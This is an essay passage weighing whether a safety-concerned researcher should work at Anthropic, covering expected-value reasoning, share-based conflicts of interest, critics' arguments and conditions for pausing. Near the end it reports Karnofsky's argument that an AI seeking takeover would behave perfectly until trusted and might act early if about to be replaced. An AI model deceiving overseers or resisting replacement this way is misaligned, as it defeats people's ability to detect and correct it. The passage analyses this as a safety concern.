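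Whether the researcher still has a duty then depends on how definite her probabilities are. If she can settle on a 60% chance of helping, she has an ordinary reason to take the job. That reason is only a fifth as strong as it would be if she were certain of helping, but 1,660 lives are still a great many. If her evidence supports anything from 45% to 60% and favours no single figure, taking the job is better than staying away on some of these probabilities and worse on others. On one common view, which Greaves considers, both choices are then permissible.

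This doesn't make the two choices equally good. If they were, promising to donate enough to save another 100 lives would make taking the job clearly better. But at 45%, taking the job would still mean a net loss of 730 lives, so the promise doesn't settle whether she should take it. Reasons that don't depend on the outcome can then become more important. Someone who thinks the company wrongs people has a reason to stay out, and she can't point to a definite expected benefit that outweighs it.

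Refusing the job is not clearly the cautious choice, because her other options may have uncertain effects too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote while at Anthropic, Carlsmith supports "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or halt the development of the most powerful systems. But he warns that such efforts can also do more harm than good, for instance by concentrating power, giving ground to authoritarian governments or provoking a backlash. So a person who avoids AI companies and campaigns against them instead also risks doing harm.

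Some people want a different kind of caution, because they think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If the researcher counts deaths she might cause twice as heavily as deaths she might prevent, the figure at 60% becomes

0.6 × 8,300 − 2 × 0.4 × 8,300 = −1,660,

and she should turn the job down. This is hard to accept when the people she might harm are also the people she is trying to protect. As with Frick's vaccine, each of them has a better chance of survival if she goes ahead.

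Cluelessness is a better reason to choose the work carefully and to stay able to stop. A researcher who publishes evidence that a model is dangerous helps regulators and rival companies as well as her own, whereas one who makes the model more pleasant to use mostly helps her employer. If she learns that her work is doing harm, she can still leave, provided she hasn't come to depend on the salary.

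### Shares, colleagues and judgment

A small error can change whether she expects to do good or harm. If the right estimate is 45% and her job inclines her to say 55%, she will expect to save 830 lives when she should expect to cause 830 deaths. This is why critics worry about employees who own shares in the company.

Carlsmith's post acknowledged the danger, but a reader asked why he would accept shares at all when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as expensive as dropping out of the race, but that the money was too much to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his family, his security and his freedom to choose later work. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

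He also wondered what the general rule should be. If only safety researchers gave up their shares, capabilities jobs would pay much better, and talented people who cared about both safety and money might choose those instead. Anthropic could avoid this by paying safety staff the equivalent in cash. An employee can't make that change alone, but she could ask for it.

Another Anthropic employee said the value of his shares had almost no influence on his judgment. He thought his friends, his stable and prestigious job and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings affected him far more. A reader answered that people are often unaware of what influences them, so never thinking about the money was weak evidence that it didn't affect him. The employee had made a binding promise to give half of his shares to charity. This reduces his personal interest, but someone who plans to do a lot of good with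 shares still has a reason to want their price to rise.

If colleagues distort judgment more than money does, giving up shares would solve only the smaller problem. Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who hold other views, and he published his main opinions about AI before he joined Anthropic, so others can see whether his opinions change. He refuses to promise that they won't, because he might learn something there that should change them. That is reasonable, but it will be hard for anyone, including him, to tell whether a change came from learning or from gradual persuasion.

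Karnofsky's conflict of interest is larger. He is married to Anthropic's president, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes that this gives Karnofsky a big financial stake in the company. Karnofsky raised the matter himself and pointed out that nobody would have seen him as neutral even if he had worked for a charity instead. This explains well why he had less to lose by joining Anthropic than other people would, but it doesn't make his judgment of the company more reliable.

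### Opposing the company from outside

Greg Colbourn replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Carlsmith's post read as a complete case against working at Anthropic. He accused Carlsmith of making strained arguments to defend something he already knew to be "unconscionable", and of ignoring the obvious alternative of opposing the company as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker and working for a treaty to restrain every developer. The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith probably just disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections were.

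Chappell's reading is fairer, since nothing in the post suggests that Carlsmith secretly agreed with his critics. Carlsmith considers the argument that people who want to restrain AI should stay out of the companies, because the companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. He replies that a pause is useful partly because it gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, and that somebody has to do that research. He adds that a company can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

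But he says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he declines to go into the details. That comparison matters most for his decision, because a consequentialist needs to know whether the job is better than the alternatives, not just whether it does some good. Colbourn's suggestion deserves an answer that makes the comparison, even though his accusation was unfair.

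Other critics reject the job whatever the alternatives. In *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, Shapira interviews the director of Pause AI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. The episode opens with the claim that nobody can be "serious about safety and work at Anthropic". This makes more sense as a claim about what a company's employees are free to say and do. As a claim about their sincerity it is implausible, because people who agree about the danger can disagree about how to reduce it.

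Carlsmith negotiated in advance what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he may write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A reader then asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He answered that he wanted to think more about the condition of public support, and might still sign. Several other employees of AI companies had signed, so working at one does not always prevent people from calling for a ban.

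### When to stop

Michael Dickens, who estimated the cost of offsetting a subscription, asked Carlsmith what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. 80,000 Hours had already asked Karnofsky a similar question. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he described what he would do if he ran an AI company.

He would not set a limit on how capable a model could become. If he had strong evidence that a very powerful AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to contribute to it and would turn to safety research. If nobody knew what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve. A pause might convince governments and other companies that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on.

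The clearest of these conditions may never be met. Earlier in the same interview, Karnofsky argued that an AI that wanted to take over would often do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of everything. Researchers would be unlikely to find convincing evidence against such an AI. He added that it might have to act sooner if the company was about to replace it, and that not every hostile AI would be so clever. Still, a company that waits for obvious signs of hostility is most likely to miss them in the most dangerous systems.

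In the remaining, uncertain cases, the decision depends on what other developers do. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, where the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so holding back is probably better for you. Each country can therefore have good reason to wait, as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

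Karnofsky doubts that AI companies are in this position, because he thinks too many of them do not believe in the danger or do not care about it. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Carlsmith agrees that some developers may rush no matter what others do, but warns that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

Under Karnofsky's approach, a company in an uncertain case can always decide that the time is wrong for a pause. Its managers have to predict the political reaction, and they have a large financial stake in the answer. An employee can set conditions for herself that don't require such a prediction. She could decide before she joins, and tell a friend outside the company, that she will resign if her managers ask her to approve a model she thinks unsafe, or if they stop her from publishing evidence of danger.
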